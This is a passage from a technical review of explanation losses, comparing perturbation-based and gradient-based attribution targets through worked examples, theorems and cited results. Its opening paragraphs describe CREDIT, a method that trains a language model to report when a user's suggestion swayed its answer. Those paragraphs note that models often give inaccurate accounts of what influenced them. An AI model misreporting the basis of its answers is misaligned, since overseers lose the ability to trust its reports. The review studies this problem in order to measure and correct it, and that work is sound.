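The statements are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on influential suggestions and the accuracy on non-influential ones, so guessing scores 0.50. CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same statements in shuffled order gave a score of 0.50, so the model had learned more than a new format. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

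Naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does surprisingly well on the same test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the model and question set. This simple rule works because models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. It can do no better than chance on the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion agree. On those cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

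CREDIT trains what the model reports and need not change what it relies on. The edited responses keep the original reasoning and answer, even when the model gave that answer only because of the user's suggestion, and the loss does not penalise that dependence. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly before training and 57% after. Zhou and colleagues write that the method "makes influence visible but does not reduce it". A penalty on occlusion scores, such as the one Kennedy and colleagues used, acts directly on the dependence.

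Learning to report one kind of source also transfers only partly to others. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy for answers from a software tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it usually reported relying on nothing. Training on four kinds of source, including tools, raised that accuracy to 0.84. It also helped with some kinds not used in training, such as answers hidden in a question's metadata, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

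## What is lost by choosing a perturbation target, and what by choosing a gradient target?

An explanation loss has a perturbation target if it compares a model's occlusion, LIME or SHAP scores with a desired map, and a gradient target if it does the same with a gradient-based map. Perturbation scores show how the model's output changes when a feature is removed, but computing them takes many runs of the model on inputs it may never have learned to handle. Input gradients avoid both problems, but they describe the model's behaviour only very close to each training example.

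### Computation and coarse regions

Most researchers who avoid perturbation targets do so because computing them requires running the model repeatedly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) calls occlusion-based methods generally faithful but slow, and *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbation and Shapley methods as less suitable for frequent use during training.

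Researchers score regions instead of pixels to limit the number of times they run the model. Dembinsky and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP on about 32 superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) per image, and occluded squares of 12 by 12 pixels. LIME needs at least as many masks as regions to determine every coefficient from the model's outputs, so scoring each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image separately would take at least 1,024 masks.

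Penalizing a region's score also prevents the loss from treating features within that region separately. If a region contains part of a dog and part of a watermark, the penalty discourages the model from using either. Opposite effects within a region can also cancel. Suppose $f(x) = 3x_1 - 3x_2$, both features equal 1 and lie in the same region, and masking sets them to zero. The output is 0 with or without masking, so the occlusion score is 0 and a squared penalty on it has zero gradient with respect to the weights. The input gradients are 3 and −3, so a gradient penalty would shrink both weights.

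### The baseline value

A perturbation score depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the masked feature. For $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ with $x_1 = 3$, the occlusion score of $x_1$ with baseline $r$ is $2(3 - r)$, which is 6 when $r = 0$ and 0 when $r = 3$. If 3 is the average of $x_1$ and the loss uses averages as baselines, a penalty on this example cannot reduce the model's reliance on $x_1$.

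Some gradient-based methods have the same weakness. Erion and colleagues point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline image cannot mark black pixels as important. The plain input gradient needs no baseline.

In text, the usual baselines are a vector of zeros or a padding symbol. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models are not trained to treat either as missing information. Its own model was trained to fill in hidden words, so it has a symbol for missing information, which models trained only to predict the next word lack.

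### Outputs on masked inputs

A masked photograph looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and the model may react to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. Most predictions had little to do with the picture once a quarter of it was black. With half of the patches gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

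This bias carries over into attribution maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps of the ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed hardly more than random maps do. In another test, removing the regions that the network's LIME maps ranked highest changed the prediction about as often as removing random regions. An explanation loss on such maps would partly train the model's reaction to black or grey squares.

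Jain and colleagues found that leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input largely avoided the bias. The transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so the missing ones need no baseline value. For the ResNet, retraining on images with half of the patches removed at random reduced the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that takes less work and applies to any model, but notes that it leaves other biases in place.

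Retraining is awkward for someone who wants to explain a finished model, because it produces a different model. This matters less during training, when the weights are changing anyway. Yoshikawa and Iwata argue that their loss counteracts missingness bias by itself, because it evaluates the model on masked images at every step. That is plausible for the insertion part of the loss, which rewards the correct class when only some pixels are visible. It is less convincing for the deletion part, which rewards low confidence when important pixels are hidden, because a model could achieve this by recognising the mask.

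Phang and colleagues note a related problem with methods that search for the best mask. The mask can work like an adversarial attack, changing a fixed classifier's output without marking the evidence the classifier uses. When they trained masks to hide the evidence from a fixed classifier, the masks located objects very poorly.

### Sampling noise in the loss

SHAP, RISE and most versions of LIME use a random sample of masks, so each training step sees only an estimate $\hat\phi$ of a score. Let $\phi$ be the average of this estimate over all possible samples, and $t$ the target. The error in one step is

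$$\hat\phi - t = (\phi - t) + (\hat\phi - \phi).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and the cross term $2(\phi - t)(\hat\phi - \phi)$. The cross term averages to zero, because $\hat\phi - \phi$ does. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi - t)^2\big] = (\phi - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi).$$

The variance depends on the weights, so training reduces it too, even at the expense of the error that the loss was meant to reduce. Take the model $f(x) = c\,x_1x_2$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The effect of removing $x_1$ is $c$ if $x_2$ is present and 0 if $x_2$ is masked. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of the two, $c/2$. Suppose each training step picks one of these cases at random and the target is 1. The correct weight is $c = 2$, but the expected loss is

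$$\Big(\frac{c}{2} - 1\Big)^2 + \frac{c^2}{4},$$

which is smallest at $c = 1$. The model ends up with a score of 0.5, half of what the loss asked for. Averaging ten random draws per step reduces the variance to a tenth, and the best weight becomes 1.82, with a score of 0.91.

In this example, the variance arises because the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. The noise therefore pushes the model towards features that act independently. Some users may welcome this side effect, since LIME describes such models well.

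The bias disappears if each step draws two independent samples of masks and multiplies their errors. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi_1 - t)(\hat\phi_2 - t)\big] = (\phi - t)^2 .$$

At $c = 2$, each error in the example is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The product is also 1 or −1, and averages to zero, as it should. Unlike a square, a single product can be negative, so only the average over many steps is meaningful. The available masks can be divided between the two samples, but this makes the loss noisier.

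This correction is known in other fields. *A Unified Heat-Ball Framework for Fokker–Planck Equations* (2026) uses it when fitting approximate solutions to equations from physics, where the variance term favours solutions that are too smooth. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the variance instead, and reports that no comparable correction seems to exist for absolute differences. Plain occlusion needs neither method because it doesn't sample. If LIME reuses the same masks at every step, the variance term also disappears, but any error from those masks becomes permanent. Expected gradients has the same variance problem.

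### What an input gradient misses

Many models stop responding once they have enough evidence. A small example is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a x_1 - b x_2), \qquad a = b = 1,$$

at the input $x = (2,\ 0.5)$. The evidence $ax_1 + bx_2$ is 2.5, and anything above 1 is enough to give the maximum output of 1. Suppose the model is supposed to ignore $x_1$. Changing $x_1$ slightly leaves the output at 1, so the input gradient is 0. It stays at 0 if $a$ or $b$ changes slightly, so a gradient penalty gives no training signal, although $x_1$ supplies most of the evidence.

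Occlusion detects this reliance. With $x_1$ replaced by zero, the output falls to 0.5, so the score of $x_1$ is also 0.5. For values of $b$ near 1, the score is $\phi_1 = 1 - 0.5b$, and its square has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial \phi_1^2}{\partial b} = 2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot (-0.5) = -0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi_1^2}{\partial a} = 0 .$$

The weight $a$ has no influence on the score because the output on the full input is already at its maximum and the masked input has $x_1 = 0$. Training raises $b$ until it reaches 2, where $x_2$ alone is enough for the maximum output and the score is 0. But $a$ is still 1, so the model can still use $x_1$. For the input $(2, 0)$, it would output 1 because of $x_1$ alone.

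Other training examples may solve this. At $(0.4,\ 0)$, the output has not levelled off, the occlusion score is $0.4a$, and penalizing the square of that score lowers $a$. A gradient penalty would lower $a$ there too. An occlusion penalty therefore has an advantage only on examples where the output has levelled off, and even there it may remove only the model's need for a feature, not its ability to use it.

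### Why gradient penalties need smooth models

Gradient penalties can also miss changes in a model's output between training examples. Suppose the output is $\cos(2\pi x_2)$ and the training examples have $x_2$ equal to 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope is zero at all three, so a gradient penalty on $x_2$ is zero, even though the outputs are 1, −1 and 1 and the model relies entirely on $x_2$.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse this problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to data. Its length scales set how far an input must move before the function can change much. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, control them, and a small ratio $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and a smooth function. The function has two inputs, and $x_2$ is a shortcut that it should ignore. Heo and colleagues require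 a zero slope along $x_2$ at every training point, as a perfectly successful gradient penalty would. Their first theorem states that shifting $x_2$ by $\delta$ still changes the output:

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and omits a factor that depends on the training data. The formula shows that the remaining reliance on the shortcut shrinks as $\alpha/\beta$ shrinks. It does not prove that every model keeps some reliance, because the omitted factor can be zero, for example if every label is zero and the fitted function is flat. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of all weights, is the usual way to make a neural network's function smoother, but it also weakens the response to the features that the model should use.

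Heo and colleagues propose training the model to give the right answer whatever values the irrelevant features take. If $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for others, the loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \gamma \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big),$$

where $\kappa$ limits the change in each feature and $\gamma$ weights the second term. The loss contains no attribution map. It is related to occlusion, but instead of one baseline value it considers the most harmful values within a range.

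Finding these values exactly is too hard for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. One adds random noise to the irrelevant features and averages the loss. Another uses several gradient steps to search for the most harmful change. The third, interval bound propagation, computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output and trains on the worst combination within it.

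Their second theorem limits the reliance that remains after such training:

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in $x_2$. The gap $C$ is the greatest distance along $x_2$ from any possible input to the nearest input on which training has achieved a low loss. Smoothing still helps, but it is no longer the only option, because if training achieves a low loss on every possible input, $C$ and the remaining reliance are both zero.

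Results from a small network trained on points in a plane were consistent with the theorems. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the shortcut near each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, while interval training produced a nearly straight one without weight decay.

### Many irrelevant features

Robust training becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues show this for the version with random noise and a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the correct answer $y$ in the training data, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best weights are then

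$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \ \text{ for each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$, one irrelevant feature receives about 9% of the total weight, 10 together receive half, and 90 together receive 90%. The model can average the irrelevant features to cancel most of the added noise and recover the answer. The calculation does not apply directly to the other two versions, but those also have to search or bound a larger space when more features are irrelevant.

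A gradient penalty acts on every irrelevant feature at once, so Heo and colleagues combined the two approaches and ran tests on four datasets. In their version of the digit test, half of each image was a decoy whose colour revealed the digit, and the digit and decoy swapped sides at random. The plant photographs showed healthy and diseased leaves against a background that hinted at the label, which the researchers replaced with a uniform colour in the test images. The skin photographs, whose coloured patches also hinted at the label, were the ones Rieger and colleagues had used. For these three datasets, the table gives each method's accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst, averaged over three runs.

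| Training | Digits with decoys | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
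| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On the digits, where half of the pixels were irrelevant, neither approach did well alone, but together they reached about 95%. Heo and colleagues measured the size of the input gradients to find out why. In the typical training image, the gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty, which was 0.26 of the gradient on the digit half. With interval training it was 6.7, but this was only 0.05 of the gradient on the digit half. The gradient penalty had therefore nearly eliminated the response to the decoy but also flattened the response to the digit, while interval training preserved the response to the digit without fully suppressing the decoy.

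The plant results favour robust training more clearly, although replacing the background is close to what such training prepares a model for. On the skin photographs, the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the gradient penalty. The digit result for the gradient penalty is also uncertain, because a later table in the same paper lists 28.1% for the best setting, while the main table lists that figure for a different method.

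On the fourth dataset, photographs from six ImageNet classes, the gradient penalty lowered overall accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. The search lowered it only to 93.8%, and the search with a gradient penalty lowered it only to 94.6%. This is consistent with the claim that gradient penalties smooth the whole model.

Robust training does not always take more computation than a gradient penalty. On the skin photographs, the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, interval training 2.2 times, the search 4.9 times, and the combined methods 3.5 and 7.0 times. But interval bounds become too loose in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend them only for small ones.

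These experiments support training against the worst change in the irrelevant features. They do not show that occlusion or LIME maps make better targets than gradients, because an occlusion score compares only two inputs. In the cosine example, replacing $x_2 = 1$ with a baseline of zero leaves the output at 1. The occlusion score and the gradient are both zero, even though the output changes sharply for values of $x_2$ between 0 and 1.

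### Averaging gradients along a path

Gradient-based methods can also look further than the immediate neighbourhood. Integrated gradients does so along its path. In the saturated example, let the path run from a reference input of $(0, 0)$ to $(2,\ 0.5)$. The output rises during the first 40% of the path and then stays at 1, so the score of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + 0.5b} = 0.8 .$$

The derivative of $\phi_1^2$ is 0.256 with respect to $a$ and −0.256 with respect to $b$. Training therefore raises $b$, as with occlusion, but also lowers $a$, the weight responsible for the unwanted reliance. In a ReLU network, backpropagation does not account for how the levelling-off point moves when the weights change. It computes derivatives of 1.28 and 0 instead, so training still lowers $a$.

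Erion and colleagues argue that saturation cannot hide all of the evidence from expected gradients, because the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the references. Their smoothness penalty made an image classifier far more robust to noise when applied to expected gradients, but not when applied to input gradients.

One test on artificial data kept the features with the highest positive attribution scores and replaced the others with their averages. Expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, input gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03, where higher is better. The test masks features, so it favours methods that compare an input with a baseline.

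Averaging does not always help in training. On the digits with decoys, Heo and colleagues reached only 17.6% in the worst group with an integrated-gradients penalty, compared with 46.2% with the input-gradient penalty. They did not test expected gradients. The cosine example shows one way averaging can fail. If only one feature changes, rises and falls in the output along the path cancel, so the feature's integrated-gradients score equals the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which is its occlusion score with the same baseline.

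### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Positive and negative slopes cannot cancel if the loss penalises the largest gradient instead of the average. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose this penalty, which they call R4. Two of them had worked on the robust-training paper. Their explanation loss is

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon}\big\|\, m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m \odot \xi)\,\big\| ,$$

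the largest gradient on the irrelevant features when those features move by up to $\epsilon$. If this maximum is $\delta^*$, then moving from $x$ to another point $x'$ in the same neighbourhood changes the output by at most $\delta^*\|x' - x\|$, because the slope never exceeds $\delta^*$ on the way. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound. Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative, which is not true in general, but the simple argument does not need that assumption.

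The penalty works only if the neighbourhood is large enough. In the saturated example, the output starts to respond to $x_1$ when $x_1$ falls below 0.5, which is 1.5 less than its actual value of 2. The penalty is still zero if $\epsilon$ is 1, but if $\epsilon$ is 2, the largest gradient in the neighbourhood is $a$, and training lowers it.

Finding the largest gradient is as hard as finding the worst change in robust training, and the three versions of R4 use similar approximations: random samples, a search, and interval bounds. The search follows the derivative of the gradient with respect to the input. For a raw class score in a ReLU network, this derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the search has a direction to follow only if it uses the gradient of a probability or a loss. The published formulas for all three versions measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood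 instead of how large it is. Taken literally, they would allow a linear model to rely on a shortcut, so the formula above is a better basis for reproducing the method.

Ghitu and colleagues used the same plant and skin datasets, the easier digit test with squares in the corners, and film reviews with an added name that revealed whether the review was positive. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

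| Training | Digits with corner squares | Plants | Skin lesions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 0.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SmoothGrad penalty | 85.3% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Robust interval training and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% | not tested |
| R4, random samples | 88.9% | 66.5% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
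| R4, search | 89.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| R4, interval bounds | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% | not tested |

SmoothGrad did about as well as the plain gradient on the digits. R4 with interval bounds was clearly better there, and its lead over the combined method was several times the variation between runs. The results in the other columns are less certain. On the plants, R4 with random samples had a standard deviation of 29 points. No version of R4 was best on all four datasets.

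In further tests on the digits, Ghitu and colleagues varied the weight decay and the share of training images with annotations. At a given weight decay, this share hardly affected the accuracy of the input-gradient penalty or of R4 with the search. This supports the claim that gradient penalties depend on smoothing, and it suggests that weight decay may account for much of their apparent success on simple digit tests. R4 with interval bounds needed no weight decay and failed only when there were no annotations, but its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed.

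Neither kind of target can help with a shortcut that nobody has marked. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when a model has several shortcuts, penalizing one may make it rely more on another. This happens in the saturated example, where an occlusion penalty on $x_1$ raises the weight of $x_2$, whether or not $x_2$ is a better reason for the prediction.

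## When must gradient maps and perturbation maps agree?

Suppose a new model has learned to reproduce an old model's input gradients. Simple calculus shows when its occlusion scores must also match the old model's, and when they can differ by almost any amount. Below, $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' scores for the same class.

### Occlusion adds up gradients along a line

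Let $x_{i \to t}$ be the input $x$ with feature $i$ set to the value $t$, and let $r$ be the baseline value. The occlusion score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \to r}) = \int_{r}^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{i \to t}\big)\, dt .$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also holds for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous and has a slope at all but a few points of the line. In the saturated model from the previous section, the slope along $x_1$ is 1 between 0 and 0.5 and 0 between 0.5 and 2. The integral of the slope is 0.5, which is the occlusion score of $x_1$.

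Now suppose that the two models' partial derivatives differ by at most $e$ everywhere on this line. Subtracting one integral from the other gives

$$\big|\phi_i^{\text{new}} - \phi_i^{\text{old}}\big| \;\le\; \int \left|\frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f_{\text{old}}}{\partial x_i}\right| dt \;\le\; e\,|x_i - r| .$$

This bound has an elementary derivation and holds regardless of how the models were trained. If $e$ is 0.1 and masking lowers a pixel from 0.8 to 0, the two occlusion scores differ by at most 0.08.

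The guarantee weakens when occlusion covers a whole region, because all the values in the region move to their baselines together and the bound becomes $e$ times the sum of the distances they move. A 32 by 32 pixel colour square has 3,072 values. If each moves by 0.5, the bound is $1{,}536\,e$, so the gradients have to match very closely to keep it small.

The lines on which gradients must match also depend on the method. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding feature $i$ to different sets of visible features, so the same bound applies only if the gradients also match on the lines where other features are masked. Integrated gradients follows the line on which all features change together. Adding $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to a model changes no gradient on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, because its gradient is zero wherever $x_1 = x_2$. The integrated-gradients map at $(1, 1)$ therefore stays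 the same, but the occlusion score of $x_1$ falls by 1.

### Matching at the input alone

Most gradient losses compare the two models only at the training inputs, not along a line. A one-feature example shows why this is not enough. Let

$$f_{\text{old}}(x) = x, \qquad f_{\text{new}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9),$$

with the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Both gradients are 1, so the gradient maps match perfectly. The occlusion scores are 1 and 0.1. Between 0 and 0.9, the old model has a slope of 1 and the new one a slope of 0, and no loss at $x = 1$ can detect this.

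Two models can have the same gradient and output at an input but different occlusion scores. Adding 0.9 to the new model makes its output at $x = 1$ equal to the old model's, but its occlusion score is still 0.1. Two models can also have the same occlusion score but different gradients. At $x = 1$, $x$ and $x^2$ have the same occlusion score, but their gradients are 1 and 2.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. For any behaviour under small changes in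 feature $j$, and any number, there is a model that behaves exactly that way near $x$ and for which feature $j$ receives that number as its score. The proof assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of $x$, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

This is an existence proof, so the problem might not arise in trained networks. But in the same paper, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The predictions were close to random guessing. The experiment examines one model at a time, so it does not measure how much two models with matching gradients differ.

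### When the model is nearly linear

Matching at the input does give a guarantee if the slopes cannot change quickly. Suppose the two gradients differ by $e_0$ at the input, and neither model's second derivative along the line exceeds $M$ in size. At a distance $s$ from the input, the slopes differ by at most $e_0 + 2Ms$. Integrating over a line of length $\ell$ gives

$$\big|\phi_i^{\text{new}} - \phi_i^{\text{old}}\big| \;\le\; e_0\,\ell + M\ell^2 .$$

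If the match at the input is perfect, $M = 0.1$, and $\ell = 1$, the occlusion scores differ by at most 0.1. No finite $M$ exists for a ReLU network whose units switch on or off along the line, as in the counterexample. A softplus network has a finite $M$, but $M$ grows as softplus approaches ReLU.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a broader result of this kind for inputs between 0 and 1. It covers complete methods that give zero to any feature that never affects the output, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. Any such method returns the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder of length at most $L\,d\,M/2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model, and $L$ limits how far the map can move when the model's outputs change.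 The remainder is zero for a linear model. For an image with thousands of pixels, the factor $d$ makes the bound very loose.

The theorem requires a finite $L$, which excludes integrated gradients. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01. But on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the ripple has a slope of 10 in $x_1$, so it raises the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ by 10. Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's outputs.

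### Matching outputs on masked inputs

Perturbation maps can also be preserved without matching any gradients. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and exact Shapley values are all fixed weighted sums of outputs on masked inputs, $\phi = H\,\mathbf{f}$. If the two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on every masked input $\tilde{x}_m$, including the unmasked one, then

$$\big|\phi_i^{\text{new}} - \phi_i^{\text{old}}\big| = \Big|\sum_m H_{im}\big(f_{\text{new}}(\tilde{x}_m) - f_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x}_m)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \delta \sum_m |H_{im}| .$$

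An occlusion score subtracts one output from another, so the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2 and the scores differ by at most $2\delta$. A Shapley value subtracts one weighted average of outputs from another, so the same bound applies. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives the bound for whole maps. With $d$ features, the Euclidean distance between the two maps is at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ for occlusion and Shapley values, and $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ for RISE.

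LIME's bound is a constant times $\delta$, and the constant depends on the masks and their weights. In the three-mask example with coefficients 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, it is 4/3. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the map that image LIME approaches as the number of masks grows. In that map, if all masks have equal weight, a region's coefficient is the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it hidden, so the constant is 2. With few masks the constant can be larger, but anyone can compute it from $H$ before training starts.

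The bound suggests training the new model by drawing an input and a mask at each step, running both models on the masked input, and penalising the squared difference between their outputs. This loss contains no attribution map and needs only first derivatives. It also avoids the bias that arises when a loss squares a noisy estimate of a score, because the error on each masked input is computed exactly. Using one mask per example adds only one run of the old model and one training pass of the new model.

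Exact agreement requires the outputs to match on every mask that the attribution method may draw. Occlusion with 64 regions uses 64 masked images and the original. LIME can draw any of $2^{64}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion, and training will cover very few of them. Approximate agreement requires less. The difference between two Shapley values is at most the average output gap with the feature visible plus the average gap with it hidden, if both averages use the Shapley weights. Small average gaps are therefore enough, and a few badly matched masks have little effect unless their weights are large. In occlusion, each score depends on a single masked image, so one bad match makes that score unreliable.

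The masks must also use the same regions and baseline values as the later explanations, because a match on images with black squares does not guarantee a match on images with grey ones. If the old model reacts to the black squares themselves, the new model will learn to do so too.

Ordinary distillation, which matches outputs on unmasked data, does not provide this guarantee. Lin and colleagues built two classifiers with the weights $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$, for data in which the first two features are always equal. The classifiers agree on every realistic input. But if both features equal 1 and the baseline is 0, removing the first one lowers the score before the final sigmoid by 5 in one classifier and by 0 in the other. When they instead replaced the missing feature with values that fit the visible ones, the two classifiers had almost identical Shapley values. These replacements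 keep the masked inputs realistic, so matching outputs on realistic data is then enough. Generating them requires a good model of the data, and the team did so only for synthetic data and a table of wine measurements, not for images.

Output matching is stricter than necessary for preserving a perturbation map. With 200 masks and 64 regions, it requires 200 equal outputs to preserve 64 scores, and a small network may be able to reproduce the scores without reproducing all the outputs. Output matching also doesn't guarantee that gradient maps agree, as the ripple example shows.

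### Matching outputs on noisy inputs

Small random noise in place of masks does connect outputs with gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, studied distillation in which both networks receive the same noisy input $x + \xi$. The noise is Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each feature. For one output, let $\Delta(x) = f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)$. Near $x$, the difference is approximately $\Delta(x) + \xi^\top \nabla\Delta(x)$. After squaring and averaging over the noise, the cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero, and what remains is

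$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x + \xi)^2\big] \;\approx\; \Delta(x)^2 + \sigma^2\,\big\|\nabla f_{\text{new}}(x) - \nabla f_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Matching outputs under small noise is therefore approximately the same as matching outputs and input gradients together, and it needs no double backpropagation.

The result assumes squared error and noise small enough for the linear approximation. Srinivas and Fleuret give the remaining error as order $\sigma^4$. But a curved network adds a term of order $\sigma^2$, proportional to the output difference $\Delta(x)$ times the sum of the second derivatives of $\Delta$. This term is zero when the outputs match, or when both networks are linear throughout the noisy region.

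A loss computed with small noise misses the same differences between models as the gradient does. In the counterexample, with 0.9 added to the new model, the bend at 0.9 is ten standard deviations from $x = 1$ when $\sigma = 0.01$, so the loss is practically zero. At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 42% of the noisy inputs fall below 0.9, and the loss reflects the difference. A gradient penalty no longer approximates the loss at that noise level, which helps anyone who wants to preserve occlusion scores.

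Srinivas and Fleuret matched gradients directly and measured accuracy, not attribution maps. They trained a four-layer network to imitate a nine-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With five training images per class, adding gradient matching to output matching raised accuracy from 27.0% to 33.4%. With all 500 images per class, it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 54.6%. When they transferred knowledge from a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, training barely reduced the gradient loss for deep layers. The loss fell by 26% for the shallowest layer they tried and by 1% for the deepest. Gradient matching can therefore fail because training cannot reduce the gradient loss.

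Noise may be an inefficient substitute in that case. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that most random directions in a high-dimensional input space lead away from realistic data, so a network learns little from them. It proposes perturbing inputs in directions taken from the old model's gradients.

### When two methods give the same map

If two attribution methods return the same map for every model, preserving one method's map also preserves the other's. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) found that this condition holds for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient under input noise, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of masking regions.

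With one feature, the proof is short. Let $a$ be the noisy input, with variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$ divided by $\sigma^2$. A result known as Stein's lemma states that for Gaussian $a$, this covariance equals $\sigma^2$ times the average slope of $f$. The two methods therefore agree:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f'(a)\big].$$

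In the counterexample with $\sigma = 0.5$, both methods give the old model a score of 1 and the new model a score of 0.58, which is the probability that the noisy input exceeds 0.9, so both detect the difference that the plain gradient misses. The equality also means that a loss on the average SmoothGrad map could use C-LIME instead and avoid second derivatives.

The theorem requires continuous features, the same Gaussian noise in both methods, and a linear fit with equal weights and no penalty on the coefficients. It does not cover ordinary image LIME. It concerns averages over infinitely many samples, but in tests on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features, the two maps became nearly the same after about 100.

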